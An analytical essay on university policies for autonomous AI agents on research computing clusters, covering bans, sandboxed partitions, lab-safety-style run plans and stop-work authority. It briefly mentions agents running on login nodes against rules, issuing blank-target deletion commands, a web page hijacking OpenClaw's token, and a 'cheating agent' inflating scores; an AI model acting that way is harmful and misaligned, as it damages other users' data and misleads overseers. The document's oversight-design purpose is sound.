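Stopping a suspected agent before contacting its owner makes sense because agents work quickly, and an email sent at midnight would probably go unanswered until morning. But staff will sometimes suspect the wrong person. Researchers have long used ordinary scripts that read the score from one training job and choose the settings for the next, and such a script could look much like an agent in the scheduler's records. If staff kill a legitimate job that has run for four days, its owner loses any unsaved work. The policy provides no appeal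 and no compensation in computing time.

### Permitted and prohibited uses

The University of Arizona also publishes a summary of the line it draws:

| Use of AI on the clusters | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training and running machine-learning models, including language models and chatbots | Permitted |
| An assistant that suggests or edits code under the user's supervision | Permitted |
| An agent that runs commands after the user has reviewed and approved them | Permitted with restrictions |
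| An agent that submits or manages jobs by itself | Prohibited |
| An unattended agent, an autonomous loop, or an agent that starts further agents by itself | Prohibited |
| Heavy agent activity on login nodes | Prohibited |
| Deletion and other high-impact file operations without supervision | Prohibited |

Whether the rules for agents apply depends on what the model can do to the cluster. A researcher may run an open-source language model on a compute node and chat with it all night, but the rules apply once she connects it to a shell.

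Arizona prohibits some of what Purdue treats as routine. In a demonstration that Lentner labels "autonomous", an agent writes a Slurm script for a physics simulation, submits the job, waits for it to finish, downloads the output and analyzes it. The user only asks for the simulation and chooses which part of the cluster to use. At Arizona, the user would also have to approve the commands and the submission.

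The student with the overnight experiment could not run her loop at Arizona, but she could still train models overnight. An assistant could help her write forty versions of the training script before she went home. She would read them and submit the jobs herself, and they would count as ordinary model training. In the morning the assistant could help her compare the scores and prepare forty more. She would lose the loop's main advantage, which is that each edit builds on the result of the last one.

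### The effect on automated research

Arizona wrote its rule to keep a cluster stable, and none of its stated reasons concern the direction of AI research. But the policy's first example of a prohibited workflow, a loop of editing, running and scoring code, is also the basic form of automated machine-learning research. Karpathy's autoresearch agent and the agent in Dublin both worked this way. Experiments in self-improvement, in which an agent rewrites its own harness or the code that trains its successor, use the same loop, so the rule bars them too.

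How much a researcher loses under the ban depends on how often she runs experiments. Karpathy's agent averaged about one experiment every four minutes around the clock, too many for anyone to approve each one properly. The Dublin agent submitted only about two jobs a day, so its supervisors could have approved every job, although approving all the commands in between would have taken longer. The ban therefore most restricts quick experiments that use little compute, while a project like Dublin's might have continued with delays.

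The policy would be a poor way to control self-improving AI. It permits ordinary model training regardless of the model's purpose, so a laboratory could train a better coding agent on Arizona's machines as long as a person started each job. It would prohibit the student's loop even if the loop only made a model better at telling finches from sparrows. The policy is therefore not an example of a university deciding to restrict self-improvement research.

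The policy permits training, but its rules for agents apply to a language model that can execute commands on the clusters. Developers often train coding agents by letting a model attempt tasks in a sandbox thousands of times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Read literally, the rules would prohibit this training unless somebody approved each command. They would also prohibit many safety tests, since an evaluator who wants to know what an agent does when nobody stops it has to let it run. The policy has no procedure for requesting an exception.

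### Bans on OpenClaw

Several universities have instead banned OpenClaw from the computers they manage. This open-source software lets an AI model operate a person's computer, including its files, email and applications, and can keep working while the user is away. It resembles a personal assistant more than a programmer's tool, so the main fear is that it will leak or misuse whatever its user can open.

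On 10 March 2026 China's national cyber emergency center issued an alert about OpenClaw. TechNode's *China cyber emergency center flags security risks in AI agent OpenClaw* (2026) reports that the center considered the agent's default security settings weak and warned that attackers could take control of a machine, steal credentials or plant malicious plugins. A day later Reuters reported that Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies had warned staff against installing OpenClaw on office devices.

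Chinese universities issued their own notices that week, and these varied more than the headlines suggested. According to Blackwell's *Multiple Chinese Universities Issue Urgent Bans on OpenClaw AI Agent*, Zhuhai College of Science and Technology banned OpenClaw entirely on campus, Wuhan University of Science and Technology required prior approval, and Jiangsu Normal University told users to run it in isolated virtual machines or in the cloud. The article appeared on an academic jobs site, so it is weak evidence for the details of any one notice.

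Two notices from universities themselves are milder. Shanghai Jian Qiao University's *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示*, a set of safety tips, advises people not to install OpenClaw on their main work device and to isolate it strictly if they use it elsewhere. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences' *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a checklist for people already running OpenClaw, tells them to turn on authentication, give the agent its own account with few privileges, and keep classified research data away from it. Peking University even held a lecture and a sharing session on OpenClaw that month, according to its campus computing newsletter, *网信工作动态* (2026).

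The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2026) took a firmer line on 27 March, telling users not to install OpenClaw or its variants on any machine connected to the campus network. Taken literally, that includes a student's own laptop when she connects it in the library.

The University of Helsinki (2026) banned OpenClaw and similar "personal autonomous agent platforms" on its centrally managed devices from 7 May. Its IT staff had found installations but nobody had reported any damage, so the ban was precautionary. The university judged the risk to personal data and non-public information unacceptable. It also named IronClaw, ZeroClaw and Nanobot as examples, because an open-source project can easily reappear under another name. Banning a category instead of listed products partly solves this problem, but the category's boundary is vague. Claude Code with its permission prompts turned off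 can also read files and run commands on a managed laptop, and it is unclear whether Helsinki would consider it a personal agent platform.

It is unclear whether Colorado State University bans OpenClaw or only advises against using it. A short notice on the university's *Cybersecurity* page says that students and staff "are advised to not use" OpenClaw on university devices or accounts, which sounds like a recommendation. The news site Claw Times, quoting a longer university advisory, calls it a ban. It reports that the university told anyone who had connected OpenClaw to a university account to revoke its access immediately, and recommended checking sent mail, cloud storage and calendars for actions they did not recognize.

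Researchers showed that a malicious web page could steal an access token from OpenClaw and take over the program within milliseconds of a visit. In response, the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* told users to install the corrected version, replace any credentials they might have exposed, and keep the control page in a separate browser profile. An update is much less disruptive than a ban, but it fixes only known flaws.

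### Fred Hutch's middle course

Fred Hutch, a cancer research center in Seattle, bars researchers from using any tool on its shared cluster that sends prompts, data or even usage statistics to an outside server. This excludes most commercial coding agents, including Claude Code when a researcher runs it through an editor connected to the cluster. Researchers may run AI models that are stored on the cluster and work offline. They may also train models, search automatically for good settings, and use AI services that the center hosts and has reviewed.

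A second rule is that AI tools should write workflow scripts, which set out a series of computing steps in advance, rather than submit or manage jobs directly. A person can then read the whole plan before it uses shared resources, and the laboratory keeps a script that it can publish and run again. The rule also eases Arizona's concern about the difficulty of reconstructing what an agent did, because an agent that submits jobs one at a time leaves a much messier record. The laboratory can still automate its work, since a workflow script can run hundreds of jobs overnight once somebody has approved it.

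Fred Hutch treats AI-written code like any other code once the responsible researcher has reviewed it thoroughly and it runs without a connection to an outside AI service. For work with sensitive data, the researcher should understand "what every line does". This standard seems to rule out the student's loop even with an offline model, because the agent would run each edit before the researcher had read it. Many researchers do not hold their colleagues' code to such a demanding standard.

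Fred Hutch researchers can call an outside AI service from the cluster with a formally approved and documented exception, and staff should request an AI Review before any work with protected or restricted data. These procedures concern where data go, and the center offers no comparable route for a researcher who wants an agent to submit its own jobs.

### Whether a ban removes the risk

A ban protects other users of the cluster if people obey it. With no unattended agents running there, none can delete another group's files or freeze the scheduler overnight. The computing center also doesn't have to assess sandboxes or keep up with each new version of Claude Code. Lifting a ban is easier than recovering deleted data, and a center with little experience of agents may reasonably want to wait before allowing them.

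Keeping agents off shared machines moves much of the risk to researchers' own computers. Aalto University tells users that an agent running only on their own computer is not a problem for the cluster, but can still expose them to many of the same problems, such as lost files and leaked keys. Some work may also move to private accounts, where the university cannot see it.

A ban is also hard to enforce. Helsinki's staff can look for unwanted software on the laptops they manage, but a cluster operator often sees only commands from a valid account, which may have been sent by the account holder or by an agent on the account holder's laptop. At Harvard, agents ran computations on the login nodes although the rules prohibited it. Arizona's ban will probably deter researchers who read policies and worry about losing access. It also gives staff clear authority when they notice a problem, but it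 cannot stop an agent they don't notice.

Narrower prohibitions could remove some of the same risks. Clemson University's *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto* requires users to start agents inside a Slurm allocation on a compute node, never on a login node, and prohibits rapid loops of scheduler commands. An agent that runs heavy code in that allocation uses resources the researcher has already reserved. It could still delete her laboratory's files, so Clemson's rule addresses only part of Arizona's concern.

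### An isolated partition with an exception procedure

A university could instead set aside machines for unattended agents. On a cluster, these could be a partition, a group of nodes that the scheduler manages separately. An ordinary partition would only partly isolate the agents, because its nodes usually share storage and a scheduler with the rest of the cluster. An agent there could still delete shared files or flood Slurm with queries.

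Proper isolation would need a separate entry machine, storage where the agent cannot write to other people's data, and either a separate scheduler or none. Aalto already provides such an entry machine for coding agents. CSCS describes a container without Slurm in which the project directory can be read-only, with one other directory for output. The container does not limit network access, so the center would have to do that separately. CSCS also hosts language models that coding agents can use, and a university with a similar service could keep both the agent and its data on campus.

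At least one operator already does something simpler. Sayed (2026), replying to Clapham on the mailing list, described keeping a backup of all critical and clinical data where no agent can reach it. Sayed lets agents "run amok" on other data, but limits how many processes they start and how long their cycles last.

These measures would meet most of Arizona's stated concerns. Caps on processes and time would contain runaway jobs, separate storage would protect other groups, and accounts used only by agents would make their actions easier to trace. An agent could still do something its user did not intend, but it would mostly affect her own copy of the experiment. Where a university can provide such machines, concern for a shared cluster does not seem a good reason to keep unattended agents off them.

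A university with this rule would still have to decide who may run unattended agents on other machines. At the University of Helsinki, researchers can apply to the dean of the Faculty of Science for a discretionary exception for AI research. The environment must be isolated, the agent must have its own accounts with limited rights, and all the data must be open or synthetic. According to Claw Times, Colorado State University asks applicants for the purpose of the research, the sensitivity of the data, the proposed safeguards and the intended duration.

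Helsinki's conditions are sensible, but they can make exceptions slow to get. If each project needs a dean's permission, the university returns to case-by-case review, and a chemist who wants to use an agent as a tool cannot get an exception because her work is not AI research. A university could instead approve the isolated machines once and let any researcher use them with open data under fixed limits. The dean would then need to review only projects that require more, such as access to patient records or a connection to the main cluster.

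## View four: agent experiments should be managed like hazardous laboratory work

A university that sets aside isolated machines for agents still has to decide what a researcher must do before starting a run, and who can stop it. On the fourth view, universities should settle both questions by adapting the rules that chemists and laser users have worked under for decades. The student could leave her agent running overnight if she had the right training and a written plan, and if somebody had clear authority to halt the run.

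No university seems to manage software-only agents this way, so the case for doing so rests on analogy. The closest proposals borrow from biology, where committees and graded containment levels already govern work with pathogens. Delinea's *Securing autonomous agents* (2026) compares ways of confining agents, such as local sandboxes and controlled network access, with the US biosafety levels. Delinea sells access-control software, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI*, a forum post, discusses how US biosafety rules might apply to AI developers and describes the equivalents of protective suits and better ventilation as unclear. Both deal mainly with containment, which is only one part of how universities manage physical hazards.

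### Written plans for chemicals

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issues and enforces the laboratory standard (29 CFR 1910.1450, Code of Federal Regulations, 2018), a federal rule that US employers must follow if their staff use hazardous chemicals in laboratories. It requires each employer to write a Chemical Hygiene Plan, with procedures, equipment and work practices that can protect staff from the chemicals in that workplace.

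The plan must state which operations need prior approval, how the employer will keep fume hoods working properly, and what extra protection applies to the most dangerous substances. It must also name the people responsible for carrying it out, including a Chemical Hygiene Officer with enough training or experience to give technical guidance. Workers receive training when they start in a laboratory and again before they face a new kind of exposure. The employer must review the plan at least once a year. Most of these are baseline operating rules, and a chemist needs permission only for the operations the plan singles out, not for each reaction.

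The *Chemical Hygiene Plan* (2024) of Chico State, a public university in California, divides safety duties between the environmental health and safety (EHS) office and the laboratories. The director of the EHS office is the Chemical Hygiene Officer. Each principal investigator completes a hazard assessment and inspects the laboratory every year, and EHS staff also inspect it periodically. Researchers need approval before they buy radioactive materials or certain carcinogens. Anyone who leaves an experiment unattended must put a sign on the door that lists the hazards, an emergency contact and the campus police number.

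The standard also has an appendix that employers don't have to follow. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Hazardous Chemicals in Laboratories (Non-Mandatory Appendix); Technical Amendment* (2013) recommends that workers report near misses and that colleagues periodically check on unattended experiments. It also ranks protections by how well they work. Engineering controls such as fume hoods come first, followed by administrative controls such as scheduling, then safe work practices, then goggles and other protective equipment. By this ranking, USC's automatic blocks on dangerous commands are better than Purdue's advice to users. A university that adopted the fourth view would therefore still want its computing center to build limits into the cluster.

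### Officers for powerful lasers

Laser rules become stricter as the hazard increases. The main US standard, ANSI Z136.1, comes from a standards body, not a government agency, and sorts lasers into classes by the harm they can do. The Laser Institute of America's *Role, Responsibilities, and When an LSO Is Required* says that an organization using Class 3B or Class 4 lasers, the two most hazardous classes, will generally need a laser safety officer. The officer evaluates the hazards, chooses controls, reviews procedures and helps with training. The officer can be a full-time employee in that role, an employee with other duties, or an outside specialist.

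An archived safety manual from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory also allowed the officer to suspend, restrict or terminate the operation of any laser with inadequate controls. Southern Methodist University's *Laser Safety Program Manual* requires a permit for every laser in the top two hazard classes.

An SMU laboratory can have its own laser officer, who must shut down operations when necessary. SMU's *Laser Personnel Description* reserves this role for faculty and staff and excludes graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The same restriction would make sense for the person overseeing agent experiments. A student knows her overnight experiment best, but she also wants the results and may find it hard to tell her PI that a run is unsafe.

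### Stop-work authority at Michigan

The University of Michigan's research safety policy, revised in January 2026, requires everyone in a laboratory, including students and visitors, to suspend their own work if they believe it could harm people or infrastructure. Faculty and staff also have "stop-work authority", which allows and requires them to stop any activity that presents an immediate danger, even if it is someone else's. They must then report the stoppage at once to the laboratory's director, the department chair, the local safety committee and the EHS office.

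Work may not resume until the director, the safety committee and EHS have verified that proper controls are in place. A department chair or another designated official can also halt an entire research program over serious or repeated violations. If people disagree about how serious the problem is, the assistant vice president for EHS makes the final decision. The assistant vice president can also order an immediate stop when a hazard could cause death, serious injury, or significant damage to the environment or infrastructure.

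Michigan has made it much easier to stop work than to restart it. The same approach suits agents, because stopping the student's run by mistake would waste a few hours of computing, while failing to stop it could destroy another group's data. But if restarting after every false alarm required three approvals, researchers would soon hesitate to report anything. For a run that could damage only its own output, the PI's approval should be enough.

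After a near miss, the director of a Michigan laboratory must send EHS a form so that others can learn from it. Under the policy, these reports are not for punishment. Agents produce many near misses. Zheng and colleagues found deletion commands at Harvard with the target folder left blank, and each one that did no damage would have deserved a report. A computing center that received ten such reports could block these commands before another one emptied a user's directory.

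Michigan also expects faculty who run hazardous laboratories to be on campus at least two or three days a week. Before a long absence, they must name another faculty member or a permanent staff member, not a student, to oversee safety. The absent faculty member remains accountable. A professor whose students run agents while she is on sabbatical could name a deputy in the same way.

### Counterparts for agents

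Most of these measures have a plausible equivalent for agent experiments:

| Physical safety | Agent experiments |
|---|---|
| Chemical Hygiene Plan | A one-page plan for each kind of run, with a yearly review |
| Chemical or laser safety officer | A named specialist who understands both clusters and agent software |
| Laser classes | Levels that reflect what the agent can reach and whether anyone is watching |
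| Training before a new exposure | A short practical course before a researcher first turns off approval prompts |
| Tests of fume hoods | Tests in which staff try to break out of the sandbox |
| Laboratory inspections | Checks that an agent's actual permissions match its plan |
| Sign on the door | An entry in a shared list with the run's owner and a phone number |
| Near-miss report | A report, without blame, of a deletion, leak or runaway job that somebody caught in time |

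Hazard classes are the hardest part to apply to agents. A laser's class normally stays the same from day to day, but a researcher can make an agent far more autonomous by changing one setting. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) offers a partial solution by rating what an organization authorizes an agent to do, regardless of what the agent could do. On its five-level scale, a level 1 agent acts only when a person asks it to. At level 3, it carries out multi-step tasks while a person supervises and can interrupt or reverse its work. At level 4, rules set in advance largely replace live supervision.

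The overnight run would probably be at level 4. A university could require a written plan only at that level and above, just as SMU requires permits only for its most hazardous lasers. Researchers who approve each command would then have no extra paperwork.

Containment should also affect the level. A product containing a powerful laser can be in a low hazard class if its case keeps the beam in. Similarly, an agent in a well-tested container could qualify for lighter rules than the same agent with full access to a researcher's account.

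### A one-page plan for the overnight run

The University of Kentucky's *Lab-Specific Chemical Hygiene Plan* (2025) is a template whose cover page lists the PI, the Chemical Hygiene Officer, an emergency contact and the rooms covered. A plan for agents could start the same way, with machines and accounts in place of rooms. If a Kentucky laboratory has no designated officer, the PI takes the role. That default would work less well for agents, because many PIs know less about them than their students do.

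OSHA suggests assessing a chemical experiment by asking what the hazards are, what the worst outcome could be, how to prevent it, how to protect people from the hazards, and what to do if something goes wrong. For the student, the most likely problems are a wasted night and some damaged files. At worst, the agent might destroy her laboratory's only copy of a dataset, or leak a key that gives a stranger access to the cluster. Read-only access would prevent the agent from damaging the dataset, and a backup would protect the laboratory if that failed. She can avoid the leak by keeping keys where the agent can't read them.

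The plan below assumes that the computing center provides a container in which the agent cannot submit new jobs. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | The student runs the experiment. Her PI signs the plan and names a staff member as deputy. |
| Task | Improve the accuracy of a bird-recognition model by editing one training script |
| Permissions | Write to a copy of the script and to one output folder; read the training data and the test set; no access to Slurm, home directories or keys |
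| Network access | The model provider's address only |
| Time and spending limits | One GPU from 7 p.m. to 5 a.m.; 20 minutes for each training run; $50 in model fees; 200 gigabytes of output |
| Logs | Every command, file change and score, saved where the agent cannot alter them |
| Stop conditions | The run reaches any overall limit; three training runs fail in a row; the agent tries to open a blocked file or address; accuracy jumps by more than ten percentage points at once |
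| Whom to call | The student, then the deputy; the computing center's emergency number if the problem affects other users |
| Restart | The student may restart the run after failed training runs. After a blocked action, the PI and the center's specialist read the log first. |

The time limits allow at most 30 training runs, few enough for the student to read every change the next day. A sudden jump in accuracy is on the list because it more often comes from a scoring error or a cheating agent than from a real discovery.

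A program outside the agent has to enforce the stop conditions. The University of Kansas tells users to stop an agent immediately if it visits unexpected sites, handles sensitive data or starts making changes they did not intend, but a sleeping student can't do this. A program can easily detect a forbidden address or folder, but it can't reliably tell which changes the student intended, so the plan lets the agent write in only two places. The University of Vermont also recommends logging what agents do, and the log is most useful if the agent can't overwrite it by accident.

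*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action during a long run. It recommends human decisions at set points, with more oversight for actions that are risky or hard to reverse. In the student's plan, people make decisions before the run, after a serious stop and the next morning.

The document also recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. After twenty runs without problems, a student could reasonably ask to run an agent for a whole weekend. However, a good record with one version of a model is weaker evidence about the next, so the original limits should return for a while after a major update. Chemists review a reaction again before scaling it up because a larger batch can behave differently. Similarly, approval for an experiment on one GPU should not automatically cover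 fifty.

### Where the analogy is weak

The chemical standard protects employees from chemicals. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it does not apply to laboratory uses of chemicals that cannot expose an employee, and an agent that deletes files does not expose anyone to chemicals. The general duty that the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 places on US employers, quoted in OSHAcademy's *The Standards*, covers only hazards that could kill or seriously injure employees. A university could still adopt the methods voluntarily, but it would have to enforce them itself, without the threat of federal inspections and fines.

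Universities' own safety policies extend somewhat further. Michigan's policy applies to activities with "potentially hazardous materials or equipment", but its stop-work authority covers dangers to infrastructure as well as people. The *Harvard Environmental Health and Safety Policy* allows a safety officer in each school to stop imminent hazards to people, property or the environment. Stony Brook University's *Environmental Health & Safety Policy* gives EHS similar power over immediate hazards to "life, health or property".

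These policies were probably meant for fires, floods and toxic spills. A safety officer could argue that they also cover agents, because a cluster is infrastructure and research data are property, but an officer should not have to test a new interpretation while an agent is deleting files. A university that wants these powers to cover agents should amend its policy to include them.

Expertise is a more practical problem. The chemical standard requires an officer who is qualified to give technical guidance, and by that test most EHS staff should not be in charge of agents. They know how to store solvents safely, but not how to tell whether a software container exposes a user's home directory. Universities could follow the laser model, in which the safety officer can hold the role alongside another job. An engineer at the research computing center could become the agent safety officer, and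 EHS could contribute its forms, training methods and experience with reluctant professors.

Software is also easier to move than a laser. EHS can control some dangerous chemicals at the point of purchase, as Chico State does, but a student can download an agent at home for free, copy it to ten machines and direct it at a cluster in another state. A list of every agent on campus would soon be out of date. Registering unattended runs on university machines and accounts would be more practical.

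Stopping an agent takes more work than switching off a laser. If a student closes her laptop, the jobs her agent has already submitted will keep running. If staff cancel those jobs, the agent may submit more through a login that is still open. Stopping the agent completely therefore requires ending its program, canceling its jobs and revoking its access.

Informal checks by colleagues won't help much with agents, because a passer-by may notice smoke but can't see what is happening inside a software container. Other differences make agents easier to manage than chemicals. A cluster can record every command, while no chemistry laboratory records every movement of a researcher's hands. The university can also copy a dataset before the experiment and restore it afterwards. Burns and poisonings can't be reversed this way, which is a good reason for physical safety rules to be stricter. When an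 agent can damage only copies of the student's own files, a one-page plan with enforced limits seems sufficient. Permits and regular inspections make more sense for agents with access to shared data or credentials.

### Agents that control instruments

When an agent operates a furnace, a robot arm or a laser, the physical hazard already falls within EHS's authority whether a person or a program gives the commands, so the university doesn't need an analogy to hazardous laboratory work. A self-driving laboratory, in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, still needs a chemical hygiene plan if its staff could be exposed to hazardous chemicals.

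Fully autonomous physical experiments were still uncommon in mid-2026. In July, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, reviewed the best-funded efforts to automate discovery and found that systems had completed the whole research loop without human intervention only on computers. They nevertheless made safety and governance, which they had treated as a side issue a year earlier, one of the seven main parts of their two-year roadmap.

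Existing laboratory rules mostly assume that a trained person is present. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for self-driving laboratories, gives the example of a chemist who recognizes the first signs of a runaway reaction and acts before it gets worse. A language model can write a valid command that overheats the same reaction, a problem *Safe-SDL* calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". *LABSHIELD* (March 2026), a test of AI models as laboratory operators, found that current models had significant trouble interpreting complex laboratory hazards.

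The framework has three main protections. The first is a precise definition of the conditions under which the system may operate, such as maximum temperatures and pressures, chemicals that must not come into contact, and areas that a robot arm must not enter.

The second is a continuous check called a control barrier function. It tracks *h*, the equipment's distance from a limit. A common version of the rule is *dh/dt* ≥ −*γh*, where *γ* is a constant that sets how cautious the system is. The safety margin may shrink no faster than *γ* times what remains of it. Suppose a reactor must stay below 80°C and *γ* is 0.1 per minute. At 70°C the margin is ten degrees, so the temperature may rise by at most 1°C per minute, and at 79°C by at most 0.1°C per minute. If the AI's command would heat the reactor faster than this, the controller makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies the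 rule.

The third protection is a fixed sequence for every physical operation. The AI submits a request, and the system reserves the equipment, simulates the operation and tests the result against the safety limits. If the result passes, the equipment acts and the system confirms the outcome. If any step fails, the system aborts the operation, tries to return to the earlier state and keeps a record. The idea comes from databases, where a program can completely undo a failed change. A laboratory can't unmix two chemicals, so most of the protection has to come from simulating and testing the operation before the equipment acts.

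*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a system called VERID that draws on this framework. While the experiment is still a simulation, VERID rejects dangerous reagent combinations and robot movements that risk a collision. But these checks catch only the hazards their designers thought of. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that a control barrier function offers no protection from hazards missing from its model, and that developers need to measure how often a safety monitor misses a real hazard.

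In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tried to turn written safety rules into checks that a robot's controller can apply. One rule forbids mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach. Their system identifies the two chemicals, the relevant actions, such as pouring and mixing, and the condition to check, which is whether the destination container already holds an incompatible substance. If it does, the controller blocks the action. They expanded 203 rules to 812 examples by rewording them, and trained a language model to do the conversion.

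In simulated laboratory tasks, a robot's rate of unsafe events fell from 39.5% with checks written by a language model before training to 23.8% with checks written by the same model after training. With checks produced by simple text matching, the rate was 34.2%, about ten percentage points higher than with the trained model. The trained system also interrupted safe actions less often and completed more tasks, so it did not become safer just by refusing to work. However, it reproduced the exact condition in a rule only 23% of the time, and the remaining rate of unsafe events is far too high for an unattended laboratory. EHS staff could use a tool like this to draft checks, but a person who knows the equipment would have to correct and test them.

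A simpler safeguard is to require a person's approval before the agent changes anything. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) describes a laboratory agent that can read its instruments' state freely but needs the user's explicit approval for every operation that changes something. This works well while a scientist is at her desk, but overnight it has the same drawback as USC's prompt before each job.

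*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls for physical containment standards for self-driving laboratories, including stop conditions that halt an experiment until somebody has reviewed it. GovAI also wants a central registry of accidents and near misses in biological work that involves AI. It expects AI to increase the amount and speed of biological work and to attract laboratories with little safety experience, so accidents may become more common even if nobody intends harm.

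A university's EHS office can write stop conditions for its own laboratories without waiting for national standards. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends deciding in advance which states are hazardous, how the equipment can stop safely and who has authority over recovery. Staff can usually end a computing job without hurting anyone, but cutting the power to a reactor may also turn off its cooling. If a chemist wants an agent to run a synthesis overnight, EHS should therefore approve the temperature limits and the shutdown procedure, and the computing center should approve the agent's accounts and network access.

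## Who inside a university may set the rule and stop an experiment

A rule that the environmental health and safety (EHS) office and the computing center must both approve an experiment works only if each office has the power to refuse. That power can come from a law, the governing board or president, the terms of a research grant, or control of the machine. These powers often belong to different people. A chief information officer may have the authority to write a rule for agents but no way to monitor them. An engineer at the computing center can stop an agent in seconds but has no say over what a professor runs on a workstation outside the center.

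### Legal duties in Texas

The *Texas Cyber Command* chapter of the Texas Government Code counts public universities as state agencies, and every agency must appoint an information security officer who has "authority over information security for the entire agency". The officer must report to executive-level management and, as far as feasible, have security as their main duty.

State rules list the officer's duties in more detail. These rules moved from chapter 202 of the Texas Administrative Code to chapter 477 on 1 August 2026 with the same wording, according to McLarty's *Transfer of Rules from TAC 202 to TAC 477* (2026). Under the code's *Responsibilities of Information Security Officer*, the officer develops security policies for the whole university and may grant exceptions to the state's requirements with the approval of the university's head. Before staff deploy a system built by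 the university, the officer must verify that they have made and carried out a plan to reduce its risks. This duty arguably covers a laboratory that writes its own agent harness and connects it to a cluster, although the drafters probably had administrative software in mind.

A Texas professor also can't accept every risk on the university's behalf. Under a related rule in the Texas Administrative Code, the security officer, in coordination with the owner of the information, approves decisions about systems with low or moderate remaining risk. The head of the university must approve decisions about systems with high remaining risk.

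The officer's listed duties do not include an express power to halt an experiment. An officer who finds a violation must inform the relevant parties. The officer's authority over information security probably covers stopping an agent that is leaking passwords, but the argument for stopping one that is only wasting computing time is much weaker. The statute lets a university's governing body deny computer access to employees who haven't completed their annual security training, but that provision doesn't address careless use of agents.

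University systems can fill some of this gap with their own regulations. The Texas A&M University System's *Information Security Governance*, revised in March 2026, gives the security officer at each member institution explicit authority to administer the state rules. A central team directs the response to security incidents, and the institutions must follow its guidance. Employees who ignore the security rules can lose their jobs. The University of Texas System's *General Security Standards* allows campuses to adopt requirements stricter than the system's minimum, but not weaker ones, so a campus could add a rule for agents without waiting for the state.

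### Delegation at Kentucky and Alaska

Where no statute names an officer, the governing board usually gives authority to the president, who delegates parts of it. The University of Kentucky's *Information Technology Resources, Information Security and Privacy* (2026), a draft regulation dated 30 October, is an example of how this can work for agents. Under the draft, the president, acting through the executive vice president for finance and administration, delegates to the CIO the authority to set requirements for access, appropriate use and security.

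The draft mentions artificial intelligence twice. The CIO may create policies to evaluate how new technologies, including AI, could affect the university. The CIO will also establish policies on user accounts, methods of access, and "access by other computing systems and artificial intelligence". The CIO could use that last phrase to write a full set of operating rules for agents, since it lets the CIO decide whether an agent may enter a university system and on what terms.

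Kentucky's CIO could also act against the student's agent during the night. Under the draft, the CIO may monitor and investigate improper use, and may limit the access of users whose actions harm other people's learning or work. An agent that flooded the scheduler would meet that condition even if it caused no security breach. Users who violate the draft's rules can lose access or be disciplined under the university's employee code. The draft also applies to students, but it does not explain how the university would discipline those who are not employees.

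The CIO at the University of Alaska Anchorage has a narrower power. Under the university's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standard* (2025), the IT department keeps a list of prohibited AI tools, and the CIO must approve every addition or removal. Nobody may use a listed tool with the university's data, accounts, systems or network. The ban applies to the product, not the underlying model, so a researcher whose agent was banned could connect the same model to another agent.

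The CIO who approves the list also wrote the standard. In January 2026 he added agentic AI to the standard, along with a clause that treats an AI tool's actions as the user's own if the user authorized them. The clause covers only tools the university has not approved, so it does not settle who is responsible for an approved tool's mistakes.

The CIO Management Team makes the final decisions for university-owned devices across the University of Alaska system. According to the university's *Unauthorized Software* list, OpenClaw has been banned on these devices since 3 March 2026. A list lets a university respond quickly to a new product, but it can't set a time limit or require a sandbox. CIOs can also reach opposite conclusions about the same software. The University of Alabama's *Prohibited Tools* list bans OpenClaw and anything built on it, while the University of Alabama in Huntsville's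 *List of Approved AI Tools* allows it for public data.

### Purdue's division of the work

Purdue splits authority over its clusters among several offices. Purdue University's *Information Security and Privacy (VII.B.8)* (2017) allows the chief information security officer (CISO) to order any device disconnected or any account disabled if it seems to be involved in compromising the university's information security. The CISO must consult officials in the department first, unless the situation is critical and nobody can reach them quickly. The order stands until somebody shows that the threat has passed.

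This power clearly covers an agent that is sending access keys to a stranger. It probably also covers one that is overwriting another group's data, because the policy aims to protect information from damage as well as theft. An agent that only uses up its own laboratory's computing allocation would be hard to describe as a security threat, so the computing center would have to stop it under the center's own rules.

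Purdue University's March 2026 security standard for high-performance computing divides the daily work among the computing center, the security office, and principal investigators. The computing center approves cluster designs, reviews logs from the login nodes and the scheduler, watches for unusual activity, and escalates incidents. The security office writes the standards and coordinates forensic investigations. Principal investigators must make sure their researchers understand the rules, and must promptly remove access for anyone who no longer needs it. These duties would cover most of what can go wrong with an agent, but the offices would have to work out during an incident who was in charge.

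Changing a rule of this kind takes a while. According to Purdue University's *IT Policies and Standards*, the security office and a subcommittee of security officers review each policy, then present the draft to all the officers, the university's data stewards and other interested people before it is formally signed. The computing center can revise its cluster rules page much faster, and did so between August and November. For agents, it makes sense to put lasting powers in the policy and technical details on the cluster's page.

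### Funders' conditions and federal guidance

A funder can impose safety measures that a university office might struggle to impose on a reluctant professor, because the professor wants the funding. Purdue already applies National Institutes of Health policies on sharing genomic data to its clusters. Projects with export-controlled data or sensitive but unclassified government information follow guidance from Purdue's research security office. A funder could similarly require agents on its projects to run in a container and keep complete logs.

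Such a condition would cover only the work the funder pays for. If the student has a university fellowship and trains her bird model on her department's allocation, outside funders may have no stake in her overnight run.

Federal guidance on cluster security does not bind a university by itself. *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a general account of the subject. A companion by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapts 60 controls from NIST's larger security catalog to clusters, where a badly chosen safeguard can slow everyone's research. It is written for security managers, compliance officers, system administrators and government program managers.

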